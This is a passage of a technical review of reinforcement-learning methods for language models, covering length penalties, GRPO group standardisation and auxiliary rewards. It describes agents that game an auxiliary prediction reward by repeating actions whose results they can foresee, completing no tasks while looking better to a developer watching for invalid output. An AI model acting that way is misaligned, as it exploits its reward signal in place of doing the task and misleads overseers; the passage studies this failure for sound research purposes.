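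Five runs are too few to show that the weight on wrong answers caused the collapses. If the weight made no difference and four of the five runs were going to collapse anyway, the one survivor would still have been a zero-weight run 40% of the time. In a broader tally, the paper reports that all 8 runs with continuous penalties on wrong answers collapsed, compared with 1 of 6 others. That difference would be unlikely by chance, but the tally adds up to 14 runs while the paper describes 11 configurations, and the runs also differ in how strongly they reward short correct answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they had few seeds. A run took about 48 GPU-hours, so ten seeds at each of two weights would take 960 GPU-hours, less than twice what their 11 main runs used.

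Answer length can also collapse without a length penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a plain GRPO run in which answers shrank almost to nothing. Nohara and colleagues saw length and accuracy fall together in a small model trained without a penalty, and fixed this by making only one update from each batch of samples.

Their ALP runs are a partial counterexample to the claim that penalising the length of wrong answers leads to collapse. ALP applies this penalty, and they used group standardisation, yet only one run failed, and it succeeded when they repeated it. They trace the failure to a numerical mismatch between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model. But they trained Qwen3-1.7B for only 180 steps, well short of the point where Lee's runs collapsed. They also filtered out prompts that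 gave no gradient. If they filtered by correctness, as in *DAPO*, they removed the groups in which every answer was wrong, where the penalty would have taken over.

Like a format reward, a penalty with a sharp threshold stops acting once every answer is on the same side of the threshold. This explains the safety of such penalties better than the reason Lee and colleagues give, which is that their slope is zero almost everywhere. Group standardisation responds to differences in reward, and a threshold creates a difference whenever answers fall on both sides of it.

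### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Removing the length term from wrong answers means that all-fail groups again give no training signal about length. The second zero-weight run shows that this may not be enough, as do other experiments.

Li and colleagues tested Arora and Zanette's reward, which ignores wrong answers, on a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. After 800 steps, the model scored 76.0% on MATH-500 with a coefficient of 0.01 and 60.5% with 0.2, compared with 87.2% for plain GRPO. Scores on AIME 2024 did not fall. They attribute the lower MATH-500 scores to the division by $\sigma_\ell$, the standard deviation of length. Answers to easy problems have similar lengths, so $\sigma_\ell$ is small and a few extra tokens bring a large penalty. The coefficient also cancels when every answer is correct, which may be why a twentyfold change in it barely changed the length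 of the answers (1,349 and 1,265 tokens). Arora and Zanette's own algorithm subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the coefficient would not have cancelled.

A fixed coefficient can also penalise a correct answer outright, as *SmartThinker* (2026) points out. Suppose $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, their average length is $\bar\ell_c$, and each correct answer loses $\gamma$ per token. The mean-only advantage of a correct answer is then

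$$A_i = \left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right)\left(1-\gamma\bar\ell_c\right) - \gamma\left(\ell_i-\bar\ell_c\right)$$

A correct answer's advantage combines credit for being right with a comparison of its length to that of other correct answers. When 15 of 16 answers are correct and the average penalty is 0.1, the credit is 0.056, so any correct answer more than 56% longer than average gets a negative advantage.

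Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, derive an equivalent formula but interpret it differently. They argue that wrong answers, which get zero reward, lower the baseline for length and so make the penalty on correct answers too harsh. Rearranged as above, the formula shows that wrong answers increase the credit for being correct but do not change the comparison among correct answers.

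The remedy can still work for other reasons. It calculates a separate length advantage among correct answers only and multiplies it by the share of answers that are correct, so length matters less on harder prompts. On a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a linear penalty cut average accuracy over four tests from 65.0% to 64.6%, and GSM8K accuracy from 81.2% to 76.1% with only 421 tokens per answer. The remedy raised the average to 68.5% with 4,908 tokens per answer, compared with 68.1% and 6,061 tokens for training with no length term.

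Lee and colleagues propose ACOER, short for Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward. Wrong answers get no length term, and correct ones get

$$1 + \alpha_t\, \frac{\log\!\big(1+5(1-\ell/B_t)\big)}{\log 6}$$

The budget $B_t$ is 85% of the running average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The coefficient $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.02 and stays between 0.01 and 0.5. At each update, it grows by 2%, or shrinks by 5% if accuracy has dropped by at least 2 points over the last 100 steps.

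Lee and colleagues cannot have run exactly the printed formula, because its logarithm is undefined once an answer is 20% over budget, which is only 2% longer than the running average. The code presumably caps $\ell/B_t$. Their reasoning for the budget is also doubtful. With the linear bonus of their earlier runs, each token saved was worth the same under a fixed budget and would be worth more under a shrinking one, yet they say that a fixed budget makes small savings more valuable as answers shrink. The minimum budget and the adjustable coefficient seem more likely to prevent collapse, though the coefficient can do so only through groups with both passing and failing answers, because it cancels when every answer passes.

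ACOER's results are good all the same:

| Test | Before training | Correctness reward only | ACOER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 4,091 | 88.4% / 2,134 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4% / 7,958 | 77.6% / 6,277 | 78.1% / 3,509 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% / 13,298 | 33.3% / 11,836 | 36.7% / 8,922 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3% / 9,579 | 56.2% / 7,982 | 55.3% / 5,177 |

It used 62% fewer tokens on MATH-500 with almost no loss of accuracy, although accuracy on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The gain on AIME 2025 is two problems out of 30, but these figures are more uncertain because they come from a single training run. The zero-weight reward also held up on MATH-500 with one seed but collapsed with another.

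### Multiplying instead of adding

Li and colleagues multiply the task reward by a length score instead of adding one. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), uses

$$\hat R_i = R_i \cdot S_i, \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length. To see the difference from addition, subtract the group mean from each kind of reward:

$$\text{added:}\quad (R_i-\bar R) + \lambda\,(S_i-\bar S)$$

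$$\text{multiplied:}\quad R_i\,(S_i-\bar S) + \bar S\,(R_i-\bar R) - \mathrm{cov}(R,S)$$

When every response in a group is wrong, every $R_i$ is zero. If the length score $S_i$ is added to the reward with weight $\lambda$, subtracting the group mean leaves $\lambda(S_i-\bar S)$, which group standardisation scales to full strength. If the reward is multiplied by the length score instead, every product is zero, so there is no length signal to amplify.

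Li and colleagues show that for tasks marked right or wrong, multiplication is the same as giving a length score only to correct answers. It therefore offers no extra protection there, and GR³'s advantage over Arora and Zanette's reward in mathematics must come from other choices, such as dividing lengths by their mean, which does not approach zero when the answers are similar in length, and dropping groups in which every answer gets the maximum reward. Together with the multiplication, this filter means that only groups with both right and wrong answers put pressure on length in mathematics.

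Multiplication is meant to be more useful with graded rewards, such as the scores that a reward model gives to chat responses. Li and colleagues describe it as a soft gate that suppresses the length signal when quality is low, but group standardisation undermines this. If every answer in a group scores 0.05, the rescaled rewards are $0.05\,S_i$, and standardisation cancels the 0.05 just as it would cancel a coefficient. The length pressure is then as strong as if every answer had scored 0.95. It vanishes only when wrong answers score exactly zero, so a format point added before the multiplication would bring it back. If a wrong answer scores −1, its rescaled reward is $-S_i$, which is higher for longer answers.

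In their experiments, added length penalties quickly shortened answers and lowered the task reward at every coefficient they tried, whereas multiplication did not. They also tried the Kimi k1.5 reward, which collapsed, but they give no figures for it. The table compares GR³ with plain GRPO. The first four rows use a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the last uses Qwen3-8B on a test of chat quality:

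| Test | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 52.4% / 13,213 | 57.1% / 11,079 | 60.1% / 7,923 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4% / 14,032 | 44.7% / 12,540 | 46.9% / 8,582 |
| MATH-500 | 92.1% / 3,994 | 92.1% / 5,006 | 94.0% / 1,764 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.7% / 11,496 | 42.4% / 10,956 | 41.6% / 7,504 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 / 1,171 | 90.6 / 2,343 | 92.8 / 1,178 |

The strength of the penalty still matters. With $\alpha$ at 0.33, the 1.5B model scored 89.3% on MATH-500 with 2,214 tokens. At 1.0 it used 848 tokens and scored 83.0%, slightly below its 83.9% before training. Li and colleagues choose $\alpha$ in a short trial at the start of training, taking the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage.

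### The same penalty with a different optimiser

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER* (Doing Length Penalty Right), argue that the choice of penalty matters less than the training algorithm. They used the simplest penalty, truncation, which gives zero reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. Wrong answers also get zero, so the reward never ranks them by length.

Truncation creates more silent prompts. Early in training, all 16 answers to nearly half of the prompts got zero reward, mostly because every answer was too long. Later, all 16 answers succeeded on about 40% of prompts. The model's answers settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to easy prompts dominating the batch.

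The first experiment changed only the scaling of the advantage. The modified version still subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. With the same truncation penalty, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling under GRPO, but under batch scaling it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended roughly 3 points higher at a similar length.

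That difference must come from mixed groups, because under truncation every answer in an all-fail group gets zero reward with either method. A lone success among 16 answers gets an advantage of 3.87 under GRPO, but about 2.3 when divided by a batch standard deviation of 0.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that truncation makes rewards noisy, since a sound solution scores zero if it runs slightly over the length limit, and that dividing by each group's standard deviation amplifies the noise. Their proof of this wrongly assumes that the average of one over the standard deviation rises with the standard deviation. It falls, so the training curves are better evidence.

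Batch scaling would also help with penalties that do rank wrong answers. As long as some prompts in the batch have both right and wrong answers, the task reward keeps the batch's standard deviation large, so a small length coefficient stays small after scaling.

The full recipe adds a looser upper limit on clipping and dynamic sampling, the *DAPO* filter that replaces silent prompts. It cut the 7B model's average answer from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens over five mathematics tests, and accuracy rose slightly on all five. When Liu and colleagues replaced truncation with other penalties, including a variant of L1, the tradeoff between accuracy and length changed, but no penalty consistently made answers both shorter and more accurate. Laser, an earlier penalty, did better with this recipe than in the models originally released with it.

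Li and colleagues later tested the released *DLER* models on AIME 2024. They confirmed the gain for the 1.5B model, from 30.0% to 34.3%. But the 7B model scored 49.5%, below the original model's 52.4%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 55.6% for the *DLER* model and 55.4% for the original.

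## The prediction reward whose coefficient cancelled, July 2026

None of the length-penalty experiments switched off only the group standardisation while using a reward that scores some failures higher than others, so they cannot settle whether a cancelled coefficient causes collapse. In July 2026 Yu Wang, an independent researcher, published experiments that made that change with such a reward. The agents played ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and earned a small extra reward for predicting what they would see next. By the end, they predicted this almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

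The current version of the paper covers 74 training runs, mostly on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Before each run finished, Wang published a cryptographic hash of the predictions for it, so readers can check that nobody rewrote them afterwards.

### A small reward with a bounded total

An ALFWorld episode lasts up to 50 steps. Completing the task earned 10 points, failing earned none, and each invalid action cost 0.1. At every step the agent also wrote down what it expected to observe next: its location, whether any objects would be visible, and the state of the receptacle in front of it. A program compared this with the next observation and gave it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The prediction reward was the change in that score,

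$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

with a coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1 in most runs. Over an episode the intermediate scores cancel, which leaves $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$. The total can never exceed 0.1 in either direction, a hundredth of the reward for completing the task.

Ng and colleagues' proof that potential-based bonuses are safe doesn't cover this bonus, though it resembles one. Their theorem requires the potential to be a fixed function of the state. Here $\Phi$ grades the agent's own predictions, so two policies in the same state can have different potentials. The theorem also requires the potential to be zero at the end, but here the final score stays in the total.

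Those two gaps could distort an episode's total by at most 0.1. A larger problem is that the update never uses the total, because the software Wang used treats each step as a separate training sample with its own reward. A step that raises the prediction score is rewarded for the rise, and a different step is penalized for the later fall. The prover's step scores in Prakash and Buvanesh's graph experiment had the same defect.

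When the agent acts, the previous score is already fixed, so subtracting it does not change which action has the higher expected reward. In effect, the agent was rewarded for accuracy at every step, with no later deduction. This follows from the paper's description of the software, though Wang doesn't draw this conclusion and treats the difference form as important in its own right.

### Advantages of 5 to 9

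Wang logged advantages of between 5 and 9 in size. Standardising four episode totals could not produce them, because the largest possible advantage among $n$ values, using the sample standard deviation, is

$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is 1.5 for four values. But the software pooled every step of every episode in the group before it computed the mean and standard deviation. Four episodes of 50 steps give 200 values and a limit of about 14. An advantage of 9 needs at least 83 values in the pool.

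For example, suppose all four episodes fail and contain no invalid actions. The prediction score rises from 0 to 1 on two steps, falls from 1 to 0 on two and stays the same on the other 196. The rewards are then +0.1 on two steps, −0.1 on two and zero on the rest, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. The four steps with nonzero rewards get advantages of about ±7.1. With a coefficient of 0.001, they would still get about ±7.0.

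As predictions improve, changes in the score become rarer, and each remaining change gets a larger advantage. The same thing happened with the last badly formatted answer in a group of 16, but the advantage can grow much larger in a pool of 200.

### How the agents settled into predictable behaviour

An agent that fails most of its tasks produces many groups in which every attempt fails, and in those groups differences in prediction accuracy can dominate the update. The agent controls both the prediction and the action, so it can become more accurate by choosing actions whose results it already knows. Repeating an action that changes nothing makes the result easy to predict but completes no tasks, so even more groups fail.

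Wang measured this loop in runs with larger groups. With eight episodes per group, about half of the groups were all-fail early on. The share rose to 100% at about the time that success reached zero, as it also did in the run with groups of 16. In healthy runs, the share fell to about a quarter.

A collapsed 1.7B agent, replayed for 12 episodes, visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent of the same size. It repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. The collapsed agent solved nothing, but only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3%, so a developer watching for malformed output would have judged it the better agent.

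The paper's title refers to an old puzzle. If living things try to minimise surprise, as some theories claim, why don't they find a dark room and stay there? An agent rewarded for predicting successfully gets stuck in the dark room, just as one rewarded for failing to predict does at the noisy television.

The success rate first reached zero at step 30 for the 1.7B model, step 65 for the 8B model and step 85 for the 4B model. The two larger models improved for a while before that. Larger groups did not reliably help. With the number of episodes per update held constant, the 4B model reached zero at step 135 with groups of eight and at step 80 with groups of 16. Larger groups are less often silent at a given success rate, but this does little to protect the model once the success rate is falling.

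### Smaller and shrinking coefficients

If the coefficient cancels, lowering it should change nothing. Wang trained the 4B model with three values:

| Coefficient | Size of the amplified advantages | Success late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | 9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 1.0% |

The advantages show no trend over a tenfold range of prediction coefficients, and all three runs collapsed. This agrees with the algebra, but the penalty for invalid actions complicates the interpretation. At a coefficient of 0.01, the largest possible change in prediction score affected the reward a tenth as much as one invalid action. In groups with several invalid actions, the advantages probably followed the penalty, whatever the prediction coefficient. Wang acknowledges that the runs did not log how much of the variation came from each source.

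The penalty alone does not explain the collapse, since the runs without a prediction reward had the same penalty and did not collapse. The penalty may have delayed the prediction reward's influence at the lowest coefficient. Once an agent has learned to avoid invalid actions, the penalty no longer varies, and the only remaining differences are in prediction.

Reducing the coefficient during training also failed. Wang lowered it from 0.1 to zero along a cosine curve over 150 steps. Performance began to fall at about step 57, when the coefficient was still 0.068. Success reached zero by about step 85 and did not recover in the last 30 steps, when the coefficient was below 0.01. Wang describes those steps as effectively ordinary GRPO. That contradicts the paper's own algebra, in which a coefficient of 0.005 has full effect as long as predictions supply most of the variation in reward.

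A cleaner test restarted a collapsed 4B run at step 125 with a mean-only advantage. This shrank the advantages to about 0.1 and removed the amplification, but success was still zero at all 11 checks over the next 50 steps. Because every episode failed, the task reward provided no gradient to help the agent recover. It is unknown whether such an agent would eventually recover, since the longest test of a collapsed agent, at a constant coefficient, lasted 120 steps.

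Withdrawing the reward early did work, although it is difficult to know when to stop. When Wang finished the same cosine schedule during the initial period of improvement, the run ended at 40.1%. This fits what Dai and colleagues found, that their surprise bonus worked best when they removed it abruptly after an early phase.

Wang therefore proposed a warning rule that combines three signs: entropy has fallen, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and episodes run to at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, then applied the rule once to 14 others. It flagged all three runs that collapsed, 13, 53 and 73 steps in advance, but also flagged one of the 11 healthy runs. Wang did not evaluate the rule on later collapses.

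### Removing one cause at a time

The strongest evidence comes from runs that differ in one respect. The table gives results for the 4B model with the same random seed. The middle column averages the last six checks during training, each on 32 games, and the last column is a later test of the finished model on 140 games:

| Training run | Success late in training | Later test |
| --- | --- | --- |
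| Group standardisation, no prediction reward (baseline) | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Group standardisation, prediction reward | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Mean-only advantage, prediction reward | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Mean-only advantage, no prediction reward | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Group standardisation, prediction reward, all-fail groups filtered out | 39.6% | 40.7% |

Removing the division by the standard deviation raised success from 1.0% to 51.6% with the prediction reward still in place. Because this change also alters the balance between easy and hard tasks, the result needs to be compared with the run without a prediction reward. That run reached 52.6%, about the same, so the prediction reward neither helped nor hurt under a mean-only advantage.

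The filter also prevented collapse while leaving the division in place, which supports the claim that all-fail groups cause the collapse. Wang calls this a partial rescue because the run ended 9.9 points below the baseline. But on the larger test the gap was only about 2 points, well within the noise. The filter discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples, which would slow learning even if it removed the problem completely.

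A mean-only advantage without prediction reward beat the baseline by 15 points on the later test. One possible reason is that group standardisation was also magnifying the penalty for invalid actions in all-fail groups. However, each result comes from a single run, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

Other ways of computing the advantage narrow the cause further. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps, keeps the division within groups, and it collapsed. Three methods without that division survived the same prediction reward:

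- PPO, which uses a learned predictor as its baseline, reached 37.5%.
- RLOO, which compares each episode with the average of the others in its group, reached 40.6%, compared with 44.8% without the reward.
- REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, reached 48.4%, compared with 55.2% without the reward.

The REINFORCE++ result is what the arithmetic of batch scaling in *DLER* would predict, since successful episodes elsewhere in the batch keep the divisor large. (Scaling the prediction reward separately from the task reward also avoided collapse but still lowered success.)

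Wang repeated the central comparison in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In its easier setting, the prediction reward lowered success late in training from 60.4% to 1.0%, and a mean-only advantage brought it back to 59.4%. In the harder setting, the prediction reward lowered success from 29.2% to 0.5%. The easier setting suggests that a group doesn't have to be completely silent for an auxiliary reward to take over. WebShop gives partial scores between 0 and 1, and when those scores are close together, the prediction reward can still supply most of the variation. The auxiliary reward was also larger relative to the task reward in WebShop, since the best task score was 1 instead of 10.

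Prediction rewards can help in other conditions. In a third, synthetic environment with hidden rules, the 1.7B model completed 10.7% of tasks without a prediction reward and 34.3% with one. The features it predicted captured about half the information in the hidden state. Only the run with the reward used a mean-only advantage, so part of the gain may have come from the change in scaling. When the features captured 90% of the information, the success rate was again 10.7%, apparently because the predictions had become too hard for the model.

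### Which signals are dangerous

Wang generalises these results into a criterion for any reward-side term under group standardisation. The danger depends on how long the term's variation within groups dominates the advantage and on whether the policy can exploit the term by changing its behaviour, but not on the size of the coefficient.

To separate these two factors, Wang replaced the prediction scores with random numbers that varied by the same amount but that the agent could not influence. Success late in training fell to 23.4%, less than half the baseline, but the agent never got locked into failure during the 150 steps. Random variation at full strength is evidently enough to disrupt learning, but it gives the agent no particular behaviour to settle into.

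Three other rewards test the criterion. All five rows use the 4B model and group standardisation, and the baselines are again 49.5% and 42.9%:

| Auxiliary reward | Variation within groups | Success late in training | Later test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in prediction accuracy | Lasts until the agent is locked in | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Random numbers | Never fades | 23.4% | not run |
| Rises in prediction accuracy only | Persists | 28.1% | 32.1% |
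| Accuracy on recall questions | Fades slowly | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| The agent's stated confidence | Vanishes almost at once | 49.5% | 38.6% |

The reward for change in prediction accuracy did worst. Its variation ended only after the agent was locked into failure. In the other four rows, success late in training rises as the variation gets shorter-lived, as the criterion implies. For example, the agent rewarded for stated confidence quickly learned always to report high confidence, after which the reward was the same everywhere and had no further effect. The later test fits the criterion less well. There, the confidence reward did worse than the recall reward, although it should have been safer.

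The first version of the paper described signals that stop varying by the time of mastery as structurally safe. Wang had registered the reward for rises in accuracy as a test of this claim, and the prediction failed. Accuracy levelled off at about 92% instead of reaching 100%, the rises continued, and success suffered. The criterion now counts variation throughout training, so it agrees with this run partly because it was fitted to it. The reward also shares an older flaw with the bonus for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, that of rewarding progress without penalizing steps backwards.

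The recall reward produced the opposite error. Its variation lasted longer than Wang expected, which counts as a warning under the criterion, but the later test showed no harm. Wang also wrongly predicted that random numbers would cause collapse and that larger models would collapse later. Wang's prediction that larger groups would delay collapse did not hold for groups of 16.

Every reward-side collapse had both sustained variation and an exploitable signal, but so did the recall reward and the reward for rises, which did not collapse. Wang suggests that a collapse may also require a degenerate behaviour that maximises the signal without lowering the task reward, as repeating one action does for prediction. A designer cannot yet tell in advance whether a reward meets the criterion, because the variation depends on how quickly the agent learns. A designer could track the variation during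 training by logging each term's share of the spread, but none of these runs logged it.

### The same signal in the loss

Wang also tried using the prediction signal as a loss term. After each ordinary GRPO update, the model trained directly on the correct text of the prediction, with a loss weight of 0.1. The task reward and group standardisation did not change. With three seeds, the 4B model averaged 59.5% on the 140-game test, compared with 44.1% for the baseline. On games with unfamiliar layouts, the averages were 49.8% and 41.9%.

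This looks like evidence that learning to predict the world helps an agent act in it, until one compares the controls. These are the results for the first seed:

| Extra training | Later test | Unfamiliar games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 42.9% | 42.1% |
| A second pass over the same data, without a prediction target | 48.6% | 39.3% |
| Correct predictions | 68.6% | 65.0% |
| Correct predictions shuffled between steps | 81.4% | 73.6% |
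| The right layout filled with unrelated words | 87.1% | 71.4% |
| Unrelated words without the layout | 67.9% | 57.9% |

Meaningless targets did as well as correct ones or better, so the content of the predictions contributed nothing measurable. Extra computation alone hardly helped, and another run that added random noise of similar size to the gradient was at 43.2% late in training, within the range of the baselines. Wang concludes that the extra training acts as a regulariser that keeps the policy from settling too early, though no experiment shows how. The benefit also varied by seed. In WebShop, one seed ended 3 points above the baseline and the other 14 points below it.

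At 8B the same recipe became risky. One seed reached 85.0% on the later test, compared with a baseline of 45.0%, but the other two ended at zero success. One of those two had led all the 8B runs through step 40, with 71.9%. Group standardisation cannot have magnified the auxiliary loss, because that loss never enters the advantage. Its weight did seem to matter, as expected for a loss term. Halving it on one of the failed seeds gave 65.1%.

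The trigger for these collapses is unknown. Their persistence is easier to explain, because once every episode fails, the training updates come mainly from the extra loss and the KL penalty.

Wang suspects that correct targets at full weight make a run more likely to collapse, because a run with shuffled targets stayed healthy at 78.6%. The evidence is five runs with the extra loss, two of which collapsed. If the targets and the weight made no difference, there would still be a 30% chance that both collapses fell among the three runs with correct targets at full weight.

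### One author and no replication

Wang worked alone, with one family of models and one main software framework. Most of the runs that isolate the mechanism used a single seed, and many were tested only on the 32-game checks. Healthy 4B runs that differed only in their seed ended up to 17 points apart, so a comparison between 40% and 50% means little. The evidence for the collapse does not depend on such small differences. By Wang's count, all 11 runs that kept the prediction reward under unmodified group standardisation in ALFWorld and WebShop failed, and none of the standardised runs without any auxiliary signal did.

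Training was also short, at 150 updates of 32 episodes per run, a quarter of the usual budget. Published GRPO agents of 7B parameters succeed on about 80% of ALFWorld tasks, far above Wang's baseline. An agent with more training data might leave the dangerous phase sooner, because all-fail groups become rarer as it improves. It might equally collapse first, as the 4B agent did after a promising start.

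No one seems to have reported an independent replication of the collapse by early December 2026. The closest experiment had the opposite outcome. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to predict the next observation in ALFWorld. They followed an earlier success, *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), in which training raised the accuracy of such predictions from 16.8% to 76.2%.

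Che and colleagues compared rewards for matching the true next observation, for matching an observation taken from a different moment, and for nothing at all, with a coin flip deciding each reward. The table gives results when the agent could see a list of permitted actions:

| Reward in training | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts | Prediction accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
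| No training | 11.5% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
| True observation | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% |
| Mismatched observation | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27.3% |
| Coin flip | 30.4% | 87.2% | 52.8% |

Wrong targets kept 89% of the gain on single attempts, and coin flips kept 73%. This independently supports Wang's finding that the content of a prediction signal contributes little, although the signal here was a reward rather than a loss, as in Wang's controls.

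These agents trained on recorded episodes in which another model had already chosen the actions, so they could improve their predictions but could not retreat to a dark room or otherwise make the world more predictable. Their training reward also contained no task reward for an auxiliary term to displace. Before this study, Wang reconciled the earlier success with the criterion by arguing that it rewarded the level of accuracy instead of the change. The recorded actions seem a better explanation, because rewarding the level and rewarding the change are nearly equivalent when each step is credited separately.

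The algebra has better independent support than the collapse. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, had a model answer mathematics problems without access to the correct answers. Answers that agreed with the majority earned 1 and the rest −1, with a small adjustment among the agreeing answers for how confident or evenly paced the reasoning was. When all the answers agree, the advantage is

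$$A_i = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{s_b + \epsilon/\lambda}$$

where $b_i$ is the adjustment before multiplication by $\lambda$, $s_b$ is its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is the usual constant of one millionth in the divisor. The coefficient survives only next to $\epsilon$. An adjustment worth at most 0.05 of a reward point can therefore drive a full-strength update, and all the answers may agree on a wrong result.

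Training still helped, and after two passes over 30 competition problems, average accuracy on four benchmarks was about 2 points higher with either adjustment than without one. The run was short, and the adjustment compared answers with each other instead of rewarding an action the model could repeat forever.

### The case for dividing by the standard deviation

Although the division does this much damage, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend its use in GRPO as an automatic way to choose the step size in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. Their argument concerns curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, a large step can overshoot, so an optimiser should take smaller ones.

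Take a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, so that its 0-or-1 reward has variance $V = p(1-p)$. Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature for that prompt is at most a constant times $V$. The reward therefore responds gently to parameter changes on prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, and larger steps are safe there. Dividing by the standard deviation provides them:

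$$\nabla J_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{\nabla J}{\sqrt{V}}$$

The divisor is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.14 at $p = 0.02$, so the second prompt's gradient is scaled up 3.6 times as much as the first's.

Their bound on how fast training converges is the bound for a mean-only advantage multiplied by 2.5 times the average standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives a better guarantee whenever that average is below 0.4. The multiplier fell to 0.47 in a 7B run, which used a variant that also samples informative prompts more often. The proof assumes exact gradients, a simplified policy, one correct answer per prompt and no interference between prompts. Ge and colleagues found that the last assumption held less well as training went on.

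The experiments support a moderate benefit from group standardisation. On GSM8K with a 1.5B model, it beat a mean-only advantage by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones after 300 steps, but the lead then narrowed. With a 7B model that could already solve most of its training problems, the two methods were indistinguishable across three seeds. The current version of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* is more cautious than an earlier abstract, which claimed consistent improvement.

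This defence is compatible with Wang's collapse because Ge and colleagues consider only a task reward of 0 or 1. They also prove that the gradient on a prompt is at most a constant times $V$. Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ leaves a bound of a constant times $\sqrt{V}$, so the gradient still fades to zero on prompts that the model cannot solve. An auxiliary reward removes that safeguard. In an all-fail group, the divisor measures the spread of the auxiliary reward, so the division gives a step size suited to improving the auxiliary score, which is the wrong objective.

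When the only reward is a task reward of 0 or 1, the division can do little harm. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that in a group of up to 16 answers with both successes and failures, the standard deviation is always at least 0.24. It cannot exceed about 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of such groups by at most roughly a factor of two. In the paper's control tasks with continuous rewards, the division made almost no difference except in one setting of Pendulum, where an agent must swing up a pole. Dividing led to worse performance there, and the paper notes that it gives equal weight to starting positions whose returns barely vary and those with the most to learn from.

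Partial credit can cause the same problem without a separate auxiliary term. To avoid this, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, uses a mean-only advantage for its agents, which subtracts the group's mean score but does not divide by the standard deviation. With that division, an attempt that beats 15 tied attempts gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it leads by 1.0 or 0.1. The grader's scores were noisy, so a small grading error could then have counted as much as a real solution.

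## Gates and separate scaling for each reward, 2026

A mean-only advantage keeps a small auxiliary reward small, sometimes so small that the model never learns the intended behaviour. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), who had written *DLER* the year before, wanted every reward to keep some influence. Their paper *GDPO* proposes Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, which standardises each reward separately within the group before adding them.

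### Standardising before adding

Suppose a model writes two answers, and each answer gets two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 (with the sample standard deviation). If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages are the same. GRPO therefore reinforces an answer that earns both rewards only as strongly as one that earns a single reward.

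GDPO computes

$$z_{ik} = \frac{r_{ik}-\bar r_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad u_i = \sum_k w_k\, z_{ik}, \qquad A_i = \frac{u_i-\bar u}{\sigma_u}$$

where $r_{ik}$ is reward $k$ for answer $i$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $\bar r_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its mean and standard deviation within the group. The last step uses the mean and standard deviation of $u$ over the whole batch. Before that step, totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71, because only one reward differs. Totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.41, because both do.

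Liu and colleagues argue that GDPO preserves more information than GRPO because it can produce more distinct advantages, but one of their examples doesn't work. In it, three answers score (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second, so each has a total of 1 and GRPO gives no training signal. They say that GDPO would give one, but the standardised rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which add up to zero for every answer.

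Their first experiment trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools. The right layout earned 1 point, and the accuracy of the tool call earned between −3 and 3. Each method ran for 100 steps with four answers per prompt. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use:

| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B correct format | 3B accuracy | 3B correct format |
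| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO, mean-only advantage | 29.3% | 0% | not reported | not reported |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

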